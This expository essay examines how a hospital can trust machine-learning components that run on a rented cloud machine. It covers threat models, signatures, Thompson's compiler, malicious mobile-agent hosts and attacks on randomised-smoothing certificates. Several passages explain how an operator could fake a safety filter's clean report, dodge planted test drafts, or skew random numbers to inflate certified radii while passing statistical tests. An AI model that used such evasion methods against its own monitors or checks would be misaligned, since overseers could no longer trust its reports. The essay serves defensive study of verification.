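# Trusting third-party machine-learning components when the platform that runs them is untrusted

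## Components, platforms and what it means to trust them

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a model and uses the model to produce answers. People collect and label data. A training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often many millions, that determine its behaviour) until the model fits the data, and a serving program applies the finished model to new inputs. Few organisations write all the software for these steps, and many do not own the computers that run it. They download libraries and ready-made weights published by others, and they rent processors from a cloud company. They therefore depend both on whoever made these parts and on whoever runs the machines, who can replace even a well-made part with something else.

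Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how much software such an organisation takes on without choosing it. They assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects covering every function from data collection to serving, then listed the packages those projects need, directly or indirectly, in order to run. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the 11,508 packages they pull in add another 309 million, nearly four times as many. Hardly anyone would install all 48 projects, so the total is best read as a description of the field as a whole. It may also be too low for the software closest to the hardware, because it omits the indirect dependencies of C and C++ code.

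### A hospital's image classifier

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that flags signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its radiologists label several thousand past scans on the hospital's own computers. At this step the hospital is the author, operator and user, so it does not have to rely on promises from anyone outside.

An engineer at the hospital then chooses PyTorch, an open-source library for training models. She starts from weights that a university group published on a model-sharing site, because a model that already recognises edges and shapes needs fewer X-rays to learn from. The library and the starting weights are third-party components, but her own training script is not. A third-party component is code, weights, data or a service made by neither the party relying on the result nor the party running the machine.

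The hospital has no suitable hardware, so it rents a machine with a GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning. The platform is this machine and its firmware, operating system and runtime software. The operator is the cloud company that controls the platform. The hospital is the relying party because it will use the weights it gets back and needs to know that the agreed library and script produced them.

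Serving the model also relies on third parties. The engineer first quantises the model, reducing the numerical precision of its weights so that it runs faster. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, the quantised model usually keeps the old name although its numerical behaviour has changed. A second open-source program then loads the model on a rented machine and runs it on incoming scans. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia, 0.91" is now relying on the university group, the cloud company, and the developers of the library and the serving program, and has probably met none of them.

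Each role applies to one step in the pipeline, and different parties can fill it at different steps. If a neighbouring clinic later sends its own scans to the classifier, the clinic becomes the relying party and depends on both the hospital and the cloud company. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) make a similar division in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*: owners of data, owners of models or programs, and the owner of the platform, whom they define as the party with full control over the device. They add that these parties' interests often conflict.

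### The layers beneath a model call

Classifying a scan takes one line of the engineer's code, but a good deal of other software has to work before that line returns a label. *Cascade* (2026) divides an AI system into applications, the software that supports them (frameworks, libraries and drivers) and the hardware underneath. For a rented machine, the same stack can be divided more finely into eight layers.

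| Layer | Its part in classifying one scan | Who usually writes or makes it | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Receives the scan, calls the model, returns the label | Hospital | Hospital |
| Framework | Expresses the model as a series of array operations | Open-source project | Hospital |
| Compiler and its libraries | Turn those operations into GPU instructions | Open-source projects, chip maker | Hospital |
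| Driver | Passes instructions and data to the GPU | Chip maker | Hospital |
| Operating system | Starts programs, allots memory and files | Open-source project or vendor | Hospital |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine among several customers | Cloud company or open-source project | Cloud company |
| Firmware | Starts and configures the hardware | Chip and board makers | Cloud company |
| Chip | Executes the instructions | Chip maker | Cloud company |

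What the hospital controls and what the cloud company controls depend on the type of service. On rented infrastructure, according to NIST's *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, but not the infrastructure below them. For a managed platform, *Cloud Basics*, from the US General Services Administration (GSA), lists only the deployed application, and possibly some settings of its environment, as under the customer's control. "Control" in these definitions means the right to install and configure. Even when the hospital has this right over its operating system, the hypervisor on an ordinary rented machine can read and change the memory in which that system runs.

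A change far down the stack can affect the label even if nobody intends harm. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a new GPU driver may carry out a floating-point operation slightly differently and so alter both training and the model's later outputs. This can happen while every file the hospital chose stays the same. Chips that speed up machine learning also bring their own drivers and firmware, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) counts as additional points of attack in guidance that agencies from seven other countries co-signed.

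### What can go wrong, and who might cause it

Security engineers usually separate three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the scans and the weights. Availability means that the classifier works when a radiologist needs it. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, the code or the result without permission. For the hospital's classifier, integrity means only that the agreed component produced this output. It does not guarantee accuracy, so a classifier with its integrity intact may still miss one pneumonia in twenty.

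Integrity is the main concern below, partly because its loss is so hard to notice. The radiologists know within minutes if the service goes down, but if someone has swapped the classifier, they still get a label and a number between 0 and 1. Cesarano and Monperrus make the same observation about unintended faults, noting that conventional software tends to stop with an error message, while an AI system with a wrong part keeps running and returns plausible results.

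Whether the hospital is safe from such a swap depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies in advance what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) names four actors who might be untrustworthy: the cloud platform, the supplier of models and data, the hardware manufacturer and the user. Each may be trustworthy or not, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 threat models, excluding the case in which all four are trustworthy. According to the paper, an untrusted cloud platform can steal the trained model and manipulate the training data or the model. *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, also includes adversaries with physical access to the system, which the provider's own technicians have in a data centre.

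The most important threat models here differ in what the operator does. Cryptographers call an operator "honest but curious" if it runs the agreed program unchanged but keeps a copy of the scans. A "malicious" operator can also change the program, its inputs or its answer, perhaps only to save GPU time by using a smaller model. The cloud company may also be honest but have an intruder in its management software, who then has the operator's powers without the operator's knowledge.

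A method that hides data from a platform's operator may not stop the operator from altering the computation. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting them, so the operator never sees an X-ray. But the encryption alone doesn't stop the operator from computing a different function on the encrypted X-ray, and the hospital would decrypt the result and find an ordinary-looking label. Much of the research on machine learning in untrusted environments is about secrecy. The survey by Duy and colleagues covers more than 140 works, concentrates on confidentiality, and leaves out adversarial attacks on the integrity of machine-learning services.

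### Trusted and trustworthy

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. The Department of Defense (1985), in the evaluation criteria that became known as the Orange Book, applied the term to all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, described it as a small amount of software and hardware on which security depends, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security. They added that a failure outside the TCB may make the system refuse a request it should have granted, but must never make it grant one it should have refused. For the hospital, this means that a fault outside the TCB may leave it without an answer but must not lead it to accept a false one.

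A TCB is always defined relative to a particular claim. The hospital can check the claim "this is the library file that the project released" on its own computer, so the TCB consists of that computer, the checking program and the project's means of vouching for the file. It does not include the website that supplied the download. For the claim "the agreed classifier produced this label on the rented machine", the TCB without further measures includes all eight layers and the people at the cloud company who can change the lower ones. Trusted execution environments are meant to shrink this TCB by isolating a program from most of the platform around it.

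Here, a part is "trusted" if the claim fails when the part misbehaves, and "trustworthy" if it will not in fact misbehave. A hypervisor with an undiscovered flaw is trusted by every customer running on it, but it is not trustworthy. A download site with scrupulous staff may be trustworthy, but it is untrusted if the hospital checks each file itself, because the claim then does not depend on the staff's honesty. Calling a platform untrusted therefore means that the relying party wants its claim to hold even if the operator cheats or has suffered a break-in, and does not imply that the operator has done anything wrong.

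### What a hash and a signature can establish

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with a given SHA-256 hash; trying files at random would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If the engineer hashes the weights she downloaded and gets the value the university group announced, she has the group's file.

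She still has to know that the announced value came from the group, and a digital signature lets her check this. The group keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign the file's hash. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. Lampson and colleagues pointed out that a signed message can therefore come from an untrusted place without reducing confidence in who signed it, so the storage and the network that carried it stay outside the TCB.

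The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and miss any modification made before publication. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the automated build system of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, to publish a release that stole cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that ran it. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to illustrate how a compromised build system can add malicious code and still issue valid signatures, because the legitimate system did produce the file.

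Trained weights are harder to verify than ordinary software, which an outsider can sometimes rebuild from source code and check by comparing hashes. Two runs of the same training procedure give different weights even on the same machines, because the order of operations on a GPU varies and rounding differences accumulate over millions of steps. A hash mismatch therefore doesn't show that the weights came from a different procedure. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the hash of a weights file authenticates the file but gives no information about how it was produced.

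Suppose the hospital and the cloud company have agreed on a version of the library, a training script and a set of starting weights, and the engineer has verified every hash and signature on her own computer. She uploads the files, and some hours later the rented machine returns a trained model. Her checks covered the files only before they ran. She may also have a contract with audit rights, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests, along with the machine's logs and a list of hashes it computed from its own disk. But the contract records only what the company promised, and the logs and hashes come from the untrusted machine itself. What evidence could show the hospital that the agreed code ran?

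## Why a platform can replace any component it runs

Nothing that the rented machine sends back can answer this, unless only a machine running the agreed code could have sent it. The argument has four premises, none of which depends on how machine learning works:

1. A guarantee about a component holds for particular code, weights or data. If something else produces the output, the guarantee does not cover it.
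2. The relying party sees only the messages that the platform sends.
3. The operator decides what the platform executes.
4. The operator can make the platform send the same messages without running the agreed component.

The messages are therefore no evidence that the guarantee covers the output. Even if the operator ran the right code every time, the hospital could not tell from what it received. If the classifier's developers proved it correct, the guarantee would be stronger, but the operator could still run something else.

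Bayes' rule, which relates evidence to odds, makes the point more exact. If E stands for the messages that the hospital received, then

P(ran | E) / P(replaced | E) = [P(E | ran) / P(E | replaced)] × [P(ran) / P(replaced)]

The middle factor is the likelihood ratio. An operator who imitates an honest run well enough sends E exactly as often as an honest operator would, so the ratio is 1 and the messages don't change the hospital's odds.

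### A filter that flags nothing

Suppose the hospital now uses a language model to draft letters about test results. It buys a safety filter, a second model that reads each draft and flags dangerous medical advice. The cloud company runs the filter on a rented machine. The hospital uploads a week's drafts and gets back a one-line report that 0 of 1,000 drafts were flagged.

If the filter read all the drafts, the hospital can be fairly confident that it flags fewer than 0.3% of such drafts, because a filter with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. But a program could print that line without reading anything, and then the hospital would have learned nothing about its letters.

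Suppose the hospital is initially 95% sure that the company runs the filter, or odds of 19 to 1. If the letters are so bland that the real filter would almost never flag one, an honest run and a fake both return this line nearly every time, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 even after a year of clean weekly reports.

A careless operator might be easier to catch. Suppose the engineer had tested the filter on old drafts at the hospital and found that it flags about 1 in 200, mostly false alarms. An honest run on 1,000 drafts would then return zero flags with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0067, while the printing program returns zero every time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.0067, and the odds that the filter ran fall from 19 to 1 in favour to about 8 to 1 against. A careful operator would report 4 flags one week and 7 the next, matching how often the real filter would report each number,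 and the ratio would be 1 again.

### Bad delivery, bad code and replacement

The hospital could also end up with a useless filter if somebody alters the file on its way from the developer to the rented machine. Hashes and signatures catch this if an honest machine checks them.

The code itself might also be malicious, even if the file arrives intact and the platform runs it faithfully. Its developer, or an intruder in the developer's build system, could have made it ignore certain phrases. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov wrote malicious training code that hides its training data in the model it produces. Proof that the agreed code ran would not help, so the hospital would have to examine the code or trust its author.

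In a replacement, the component's code is sound and arrives intact, but the operator runs something else instead. The engineer cannot learn anything about this risk by studying the filter.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a machine executes, so whoever controls the compiler controls which program the machine gets. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes how he used this control to compromise the Unix login program.

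Thompson first changed the source of the C compiler so that, whenever the compiler recognised the source of the login program, it produced a version that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change. The C compiler is written in C and compiles its own new versions, so he made it insert both changes whenever it recognised its own source. He compiled this source once, installed the output as the official compiler and put the clean source back. From then on, compiling the clean compiler source produced another corrupt compiler, and compiling the clean login source produced a login program that let him in.

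The method relies on a program's ability to print its own text and carry any other text along with it. Thompson also gave a harmless example of how a compiler can retain information no longer in its source. To add a symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. Once the new compiler is installed, the source can define the symbol in terms of itself, because the compiler already contains the number.

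Thompson's demonstration supports the claim that reading source code does not show what a machine runs unless the reader can trust the tools that turn it into running code. His own conclusion was broader: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." But the demonstration does not rule out other evidence, such as the output of a second compiler without the same planted change. Thompson added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels. He said he had read of the idea in an Air Force critique of an early version of the Multics operating system.

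Thompson's compiler is a malicious component to someone who downloads it. It is also part of the platform that the author of the login program relies on, and it replaces her program with another. Thompson needed the self-copying step because other people could inspect the compiler's source and recompile it. The operator of a rented machine doesn't need this step and can simply start a different program.

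### Mobile agents and malicious hosts

In the 1990s, researchers working on mobile agents raised the argument again, in nearly the form it takes for the hospital. A mobile agent was a program that could stop on one computer, move to another with its data and continue there.

In *Security for Mobile Agents*, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup imagined a software agent that visits the servers of two competing airlines, compares fares and books a flight. The second airline could raise the fare that the agent had recorded at the first, or make the program jump to the code that books the second airline's flight. The first airline could change the number of seats from two to 100, so that the agent filled the second airline's cheap flight with fake bookings. They advised owners to cryptographically seal whatever should not change on the journey, and to have the agent make its decisions on a neutral machine.

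Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán, in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, explained why this seemed a new problem by comparing it with ordinary client and server software. There the client runs on the user's own machine, where it can detect irregularities, break off a transaction and keep a log for use in a dispute. A user who sends the program to run elsewhere loses these protections, as the hospital does when it uploads a training script.

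Farmer and colleagues sorted the security goals for such systems into easy and impossible ones. Detecting a change to an agent's code was easy, since anyone can check its author's signature, but they considered it impossible to ensure that a host would run the code correctly. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) made much the same distinction in *Mobile Agent Security*, a guidance document from NIST. They wrote that a signature exposes altered code, but that there was no general way to detect malicious changes to what a program produces while it runs, because the platform might be using a modified virtual machine that gives wrong results. NIST withdrew the document in 2018 because technology had become much more complex, but its point about signatures still holds.

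Most work at the time addressed the opposite problem of protecting computers from visiting agents. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, complained of this imbalance and thought that the integrity of an agent's computation might matter more than its privacy. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle later wrote in a survey that untrusted hosts were apparently the hardest security problem mobile agents raised.

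### Objections to the premises

Some guarantees do not depend on which code ran. The hospital can keep 500 labelled scans on its own computers, run the returned classifier on them there and measure its accuracy. That measurement is valid however the weights were produced. The replacement argument applies only when the output looks the same whether or not the guarantee holds, as with a promise that the filter read every draft or that training left out the scans of patients who had refused consent.

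The engineer does not have to wait for results and can log in to the machine to inspect it. Farmer and colleagues expected a competitor to refuse such access. They also noted that a program on the host that checks the other programs could itself be fake, as could any program that checks it. Cloud customers can usually log in, but the reply to the engineer's command passes through the operator's hypervisor, so it is no more trustworthy than any other message from the platform. The timing of a reply is slightly more informative, because the operator can delay it but cannot compute it faster than the hardware allows. To use timing, the hospital would have to know what the hardware is, and it normally learns that from the operator.

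A component cannot reliably check itself, because the platform also runs the check. If a developer has the filter compute its own hash when it starts and stop if the value is wrong, the operator can remove the comparison, supply the original file for hashing while executing another, or run nothing and print "hash correct". The operator can also change what the component does without changing its code. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) gives the example of an agent that compares the prices of flowers in several shops. If a shop's computer treats two of the agent's conditions as true whatever the prices are, the agent buys there at once, even though its code is unchanged and its hash would still be right. *CSE 227*, a set of lecture notes (Yee, 2002), describes cheating that ranges from making a single branch behave differently to inventing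 the entire result.

Developers might instead put a secret key inside the filter and have it sign every report. This would work if the operator could not find the key, but on an ordinary machine the operator can read all of the filter's memory. Yee held in 1997 that software agents had no hope of keeping cryptographic keys secret from a malicious server, and Farmer and colleagues wrote, "Someone will peek." Hohl had proposed scrambling an agent's code so thoroughly that the agent would expire before anyone could understand it, but in 1999 he conceded that nobody knew whether any scrambling was hard enough to undo, or how to calculate a safe expiry date.

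Planted test cases work better. If the hospital slips a few obviously dangerous drafts into each batch, an operator that never runs the filter fails at the first one. Farmer and colleagues accepted that predictable cases might sometimes expose a cheat, but expected clever cheats to escape for a long time. For example, if the operator skips a random 1% of drafts and the hospital plants 50, the chance that it skips at least one planted draft is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An operator that can recognise the planted drafts will run the filter on those and skip as many of the others as it likes.

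The hospital would probably rely on the cloud company's reputation and its contract. Wilhelm and colleagues distinguished trust based on reputation from trust based on control and punishment, and found that both deter a violation only if somebody is likely to discover it. An operator who saves $10,000 by skipping the filter, and would lose $1 million if caught, has a financial reason to run it only if the chance of getting caught is above 1%. A well-made fake report would not reveal the violation, so an audit or an employee would have to. Wilhelm and colleagues also noted that many abuses are committed by insiders acting for themselves, who are not restrained by the company's concern for its reputation.

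These deterrents are much of the reason the hospital could start from odds of 19 to 1, but they affect the odds before the report arrives, and the report itself does not improve those odds. The effort needed to fake a result works in a similar way. Faking a count of zero takes no effort, but faking a classifier that scores well on scans the operator has never seen requires training some classifier. An operator trying to save money is therefore more likely to cut the training short than to invent the weights.

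### Four asymmetries that defeat the argument

Under all of these countermeasures, the operator can still do whatever an honest machine could do. To defeat the argument, the hospital needs a message that an honest run can easily produce but a fake one cannot, so that P(E | replaced) becomes very small. The hospital can get such a message in four main ways, although the last works only with help.

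#### A key that the operator cannot reach

Wilhelm and colleagues proposed a complete computer in a tamper-proof case. The computer generates a private key inside the case, so even the machine's owner never learns it. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. A user checks the certificate and encrypts the program with the public key. The operator can load the encrypted program into the case but cannot read or change it.

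A protected key alone did not stop the operator from rerunning a program. In one example, a shopping program carries the details of several credit cards and must reveal only one. The operator could keep a copy of the encrypted program, let it pay once, then load the copy and ask for a different card. The design therefore included a clock in the sealed computer and a small permanent memory where each program records that it has already run.

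They acknowledged that the user now has to trust the manufacturer, but preferred this for two reasons. They expected several hundred manufacturers and several million operators, so manufacturers would be easier to inspect, and they argued that a manufacturer that never sees the data gains little by cheating. They set aside the possibility of an operator bribing a manufacturer, and accepted that an operator with enough time and money might break into the case. According to Hohl, nobody was making such devices commercially in 1999. Trusted execution environments now apply the same idea in ordinary processors.

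#### A check that costs less than a forgery

A user can check the answers to some problems without trusting the host that computed them. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of work, but anyone can multiply them together to confirm the answer. If the factors are right, the user needn't care what code the host ran. Such problems are exceptions to Farmer and colleagues' view that a user could not normally check a result, because a user who knew the answer would not have sent the program out.

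Few programs have answers that are so easy to check. Hohl described Yee's proposal to attach a proof to each result showing that the program had run correctly. The user could check the proof by reading a small, fixed number of its bits. Hohl put the idea aside because the known methods of constructing such proofs took far too much computation. Researchers have since built proofs for some machine-learning computations.

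#### A second machine that does not collude

In Hohl's own protocol, each host runs the agent, signs the resulting state, and sends it to the next host with the starting state and all the inputs it used. The next host repeats the run from the same starting state and inputs and compares its result with the signed state. Hohl called the state that an honest run produces a reference state. If the next host's result differs from the signed state, the agent's owner gets the false state, signed by the cheating host, and the means to show that it is false.

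Hohl estimated that this would roughly double the work of running an agent, and measured between 1.3 and 2.2 times the original. The lower figures came from agents that did a lot of computing, and they reflect a test in which only the middle of three hosts was treated as untrusted. The protocol therefore added one repeated run to three original ones, and 4/3 is about 1.3. On a long chain of untrusted hosts, nearly every step would run twice.

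The protocol fails if two consecutive hosts collude, because the second can sign the first one's false state. To detect cheating by up to n colluding hosts, n + 1 hosts must run each step, so that at least one is honest. Repeating a step also cannot reveal that a host lied about its own inputs, such as the price of its flowers, or that it read and copied the agent's data. The checking host must also see the inputs, which would mean showing the hospital's X-rays to a second company.

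How much the second machine protects the hospital depends on who runs it. In an earlier scheme, several copies of a server vote on each result. Hohl objected that such copies usually have the same owner or run the same software, so whoever controls one can probably control them all. For the same reason, renting the second machine from the same cloud company would give the hospital little protection against a dishonest operator. Comparing results is also harder for machine learning than for Hohl's agents, because two honest training runs rarely give identical weights.

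#### Computation on encrypted data

In *Mobile Agent Security Through Multi-Agent Cryptographic Protocols*, Tate and Xu trace this approach to work by Sander and Tschudin in 1998. Jansen and Karygiannis explain it with two people, Alex and Barb. Alex has a secret function f, and Barb has an input x. Alex encrypts f and sends Barb a program that computes the encrypted function. She runs it on x and returns the result, which Alex decrypts to obtain f(x). Barb never learns f, so the program could contain a signing key that she cannot extract. The first version worked only for rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials, but others later extended the approach to every function computable in polynomial time.

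As with the hospital's encrypted X-rays, this provides secrecy but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If a scheme lets anyone add encrypted numbers, Barb can add 5 to the encrypted answer, and Alex will decrypt f(x) + 5 with no sign that anything is wrong.

Encrypted circuits can supply the missing correctness. Alex writes his function as a circuit of logic gates and chooses two random strings for each wire, one for 0 and the other for 1. Barb evaluates the gates and gets one string for each output wire, without knowing which bit it represents. To change an output bit, she would have to guess the other string, and with the 80-bit strings that Tate and Xu assume, her chance is about 1 in 2⁸⁰. She also receives the string for only one value of each of her input bits. This prevents what Tate and Xu call a re-computation attack, in which a host reruns the genuine program with different inputs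 until it likes the result.

Somebody has to give Barb the strings for her input and withhold the others. Alex can't do it because he goes offline after sending his program. In *Cryptographic security for mobile code* (2001), Algesheimer, Cachin and colleagues gave the job to an independent third party that needs only minimal trust. They argued that the host cannot receive any output of its own without such a party.

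Tate and Xu replaced this third party with a group of n agents on different hosts. With a safety setting s, any ⌈(n + s)/2⌉ of the agents can complete the work together, and fewer than s colluding hosts learn nothing they shouldn't. For example, with ten agents and s = 4, seven must take part, and three colluding hosts learn nothing they shouldn't.

Encryption greatly increases the size of even very small programs. Tate and Xu give a size of just under 9 kilobytes for a circuit that keeps the lower of two secret 32-bit bids, and they recommend encrypting only the part of a program that needs to stay private.

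## A robustness certificate computed with the platform's random numbers

An operator can also make a result worthless while running the agreed component unchanged. Many machine-learning programs get random numbers from the platform, and some guarantees hold only if those numbers have the right distribution. One such guarantee is a robustness certificate, which gives a distance within which no change to an image can alter its label.

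The hospital might want such certificates because small, carefully chosen changes that a person can't see can make a classifier mislabel an image. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Someone committing insurance fraud could alter a healthy patient's X-ray so that the classifier labels it "pneumonia", with changes too slight for a radiologist to notice.

### How randomised smoothing works

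Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times and counts the labels the classifier returns. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a robustness radius can be certified from those counts.

The method starts from any classifier f and an image x. It adds noise ε to every pixel value, drawing each piece of noise independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + ε. If pA is the probability of that label and pB is the probability of the runner-up, g returns the same label for every image closer to x than

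R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Such a variable falls below 1.28 about 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

In practice the program sets pB to 1 − pA, the most the runner-up could have, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A change of that size could shift one pixel by about 80 of 255 grey levels, or 100 pixels by about 8 levels each.

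The proof finds the worst-case classifier. When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses most has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the move. The share of the cloud it gives the winning label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which is still 68% at d = 0.2 and reaches 50% at d = 0.32. Every other such classifier keeps at least as large a share, so the proof makes no assumptions about f, but it does require Gaussian noise because the formula is derived from the Gaussian distribution.

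Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large neural network, so the program estimates it. It picks the likely label from a small batch of noisy copies, counts how often that label appears in a much larger batch, and calculates a lower limit for pA. With the usual setting, the probability that this limit is higher than the true pA is at most 0.001. If the limit is not above one half, the program does not certify the image. The number of copies also caps the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the limit is 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, and R is about 0.80.

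### A false radius from unmodified code

The engineer can verify the hashes of the classifier and the certification program, and both can run exactly as written, but the program still gets its noise from the platform. If that noise stays too close to the original image, or pushes the pixels mostly in one direction, f may give the same label to nearly every noisy copy. The program might then estimate pA as 0.999 when Gaussian noise would have given 0.9. It would report a radius of 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77, instead of 0.32. A change of size 0.5 could flip the label even though it is within the reported radius.

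Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) introduced this attack in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. They certified 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, using ResNet-110, a 110-layer network. They set σ to 0.25 and used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. They assumed an attacker who could influence only the random numbers, and they altered the default random number generator in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.

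They tried three kinds of distortion at four strengths each. Skewed noise leaned towards positive values, peaked noise had too many values near zero, and flattened noise had too few. They then compared each radius with the one from the unaltered generator, using only the images that received the same label both times. With the unaltered generator, the smoothed classifier labelled 374 of the 500 images correctly.

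| Altered noise | Radii inflated more than 1.5 times | Largest inflation | Images still labelled correctly, of 374 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, strongest | 28% | 81 times | 287 |
| Skewed, mildest | 9% | 18 times | 363 |
| Peaked, strongest | 26% | 41 times | 349 |
| Peaked, mildest | 7% | 6 times | 369 |
| Flattened, strongest | 4% | 2 times | 361 |

The share of radii inflated more than 1.5 times is better evidence of the attack's effect than the maximum inflation of 81 times. No radius in this experiment could exceed 0.80, so the honest radius for that image must have been below 0.01. The lower limit for pA was therefore less than 0.516, and the program had come close to declining. For such images, even two honest runs can produce radii that differ by a large factor. A limit of 0.501 gives a radius of 0.0006, while a limit of 0.511 gives 0.0069, eleven times as much, and chance could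 easily produce that difference in the limits.

A certified radius that is 1.5 or 2 times too large can contain adversarial examples. Cohen and colleagues attacked one of their own certified ImageNet classifiers and found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of images and within twice the radius for 53%, and a better attack might find more.

Dahiya and colleagues thought that a user would not detect any of the altered generators from the classifier's accuracy. That is plausible for the mild versions, but the strongest skewed noise reduced the number of correct labels from 374 to 314, a drop that a hospital that kept records might question. The distortions also made some radii smaller. An attacker could do this on purpose to make the user waste computing time on further samples or give up on a sound prediction.

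Dahiya and colleagues point to a precedent for controlling someone else's random numbers. The US National Security Agency pushed for a standard to include a generator called Dual EC, and the security company RSA made it the default in its cryptography library, which left users' encryption open to attack. The operator of a rented machine ordinarily has this control, but could also skip the certification and invent a radius, so the attack is most useful to someone with narrower access, such as the author of a malicious library. The attack also shows that the certificate's trusted computing base includes the random number generator, which a user who checked only the model and the certification code would miss.

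### False certificates without an attacker

Ordinary computer arithmetic can break the guarantee too. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a simple classifier that received a certified radius of 1.26 even though an adversarial example lay about 0.8 away. When a computer adds noise to a number, it rounds the result, and the rounding leaves traces of the original number. Their classifier used these traces to detect the point being certified. It gave one label to nearly all noisy copies of that point and usually a different one to noisy copies of its neighbours.

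They extended the construction to CIFAR-10, treated as a two-class problem. The resulting classifier had a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, but every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They had designed this classifier to fail. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, the correct and faulty procedures gave nearly identical results. But they worried that a company could use the flaw to obtain false certificates on a test set it knew in advance, and compared this to carmakers whose vehicles recognised laboratory emissions tests.

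Voráček and Hein's repair rounds the noisy image to whole pixel levels and draws the rounded values directly, which avoids uncontrolled rounding error. It adds little time on CIFAR-10, taking 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when the program reuses the same noise for every image. The corrected procedure gives the first example a radius of about 0.6, which no longer reaches the adversarial example. Their only assumption about the source of randomness is that the program has access to a fair coin, but on a rented machine the platform still supplies that coin.

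### What statistical tests can detect

A statistical test compares a generator's output with what a good generator would produce. The result is a p-value, the probability that a good generator would give output at least as unusual. Testers commonly raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.01, so a good generator triggers a false alarm in about one test in 100.

*A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010) describes NIST's 15 tests for streams of random bits. Dahiya and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times on streams of a million bits, and counted a generator as good if it passed at least 980 times. Three of the tests clearly detected all twelve altered generators. One checks that zeros and ones are equally common, another tracks their running balance, and the third counts how often the stream switches between them. The most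 mildly skewed generator passed these tests only 299, 322 and 805 times, although it passed most of the others at a normal rate.

NIST's tests miss the attack only in smaller samples, although the abstract of the same paper states that they fail to detect it. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for these three tests, but the two mildest distortions became detectable only above about 100,000 bits. In small samples, chance variation hides a slight bias. If a generator's bits are ones 49.85% of the time, the number of ones in 100 bits will on average be 0.15 below half, while chance typically moves the count by 5. In a million bits, the average shortfall is 1,500, and chance typically moves the count by only about 500.

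Tests on raw bits can also miss damage that matters after the program has shaped the bits into Gaussian noise. Dahiya and colleagues therefore applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether numbers follow a bell curve, to 5,000 shaped values from each skewed or peaked generator. In a single run, the test detected all but the mildest peaked generator, which had a p-value of 0.045. When they repeated the test 1,000 times, that generator also failed too often. No single kind of test was best throughout, because the flattened generators were the easiest to detect from their bits and the hardest from their shaped noise. One of the six bell-curve tests also rejected NumPy's unaltered generator at 100,000 values.

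A bad generator can still pass a long series of tests. Bassham and colleagues warn that no set of statistical tests can absolutely certify a generator for a particular use, and that testing cannot replace an analysis of its design. NIST (2022) has since decided to revise its test suite. Continuous testing would also be slow. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies takes about 31 million random numbers, and according to Dahiya and colleagues, the NIST suite already takes hours to run.

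A dishonest operator can get past all these tests more easily by supplying good numbers during testing and distorted ones during certification. The test results are then accurate, but they describe numbers that were not used to certify the X-ray.

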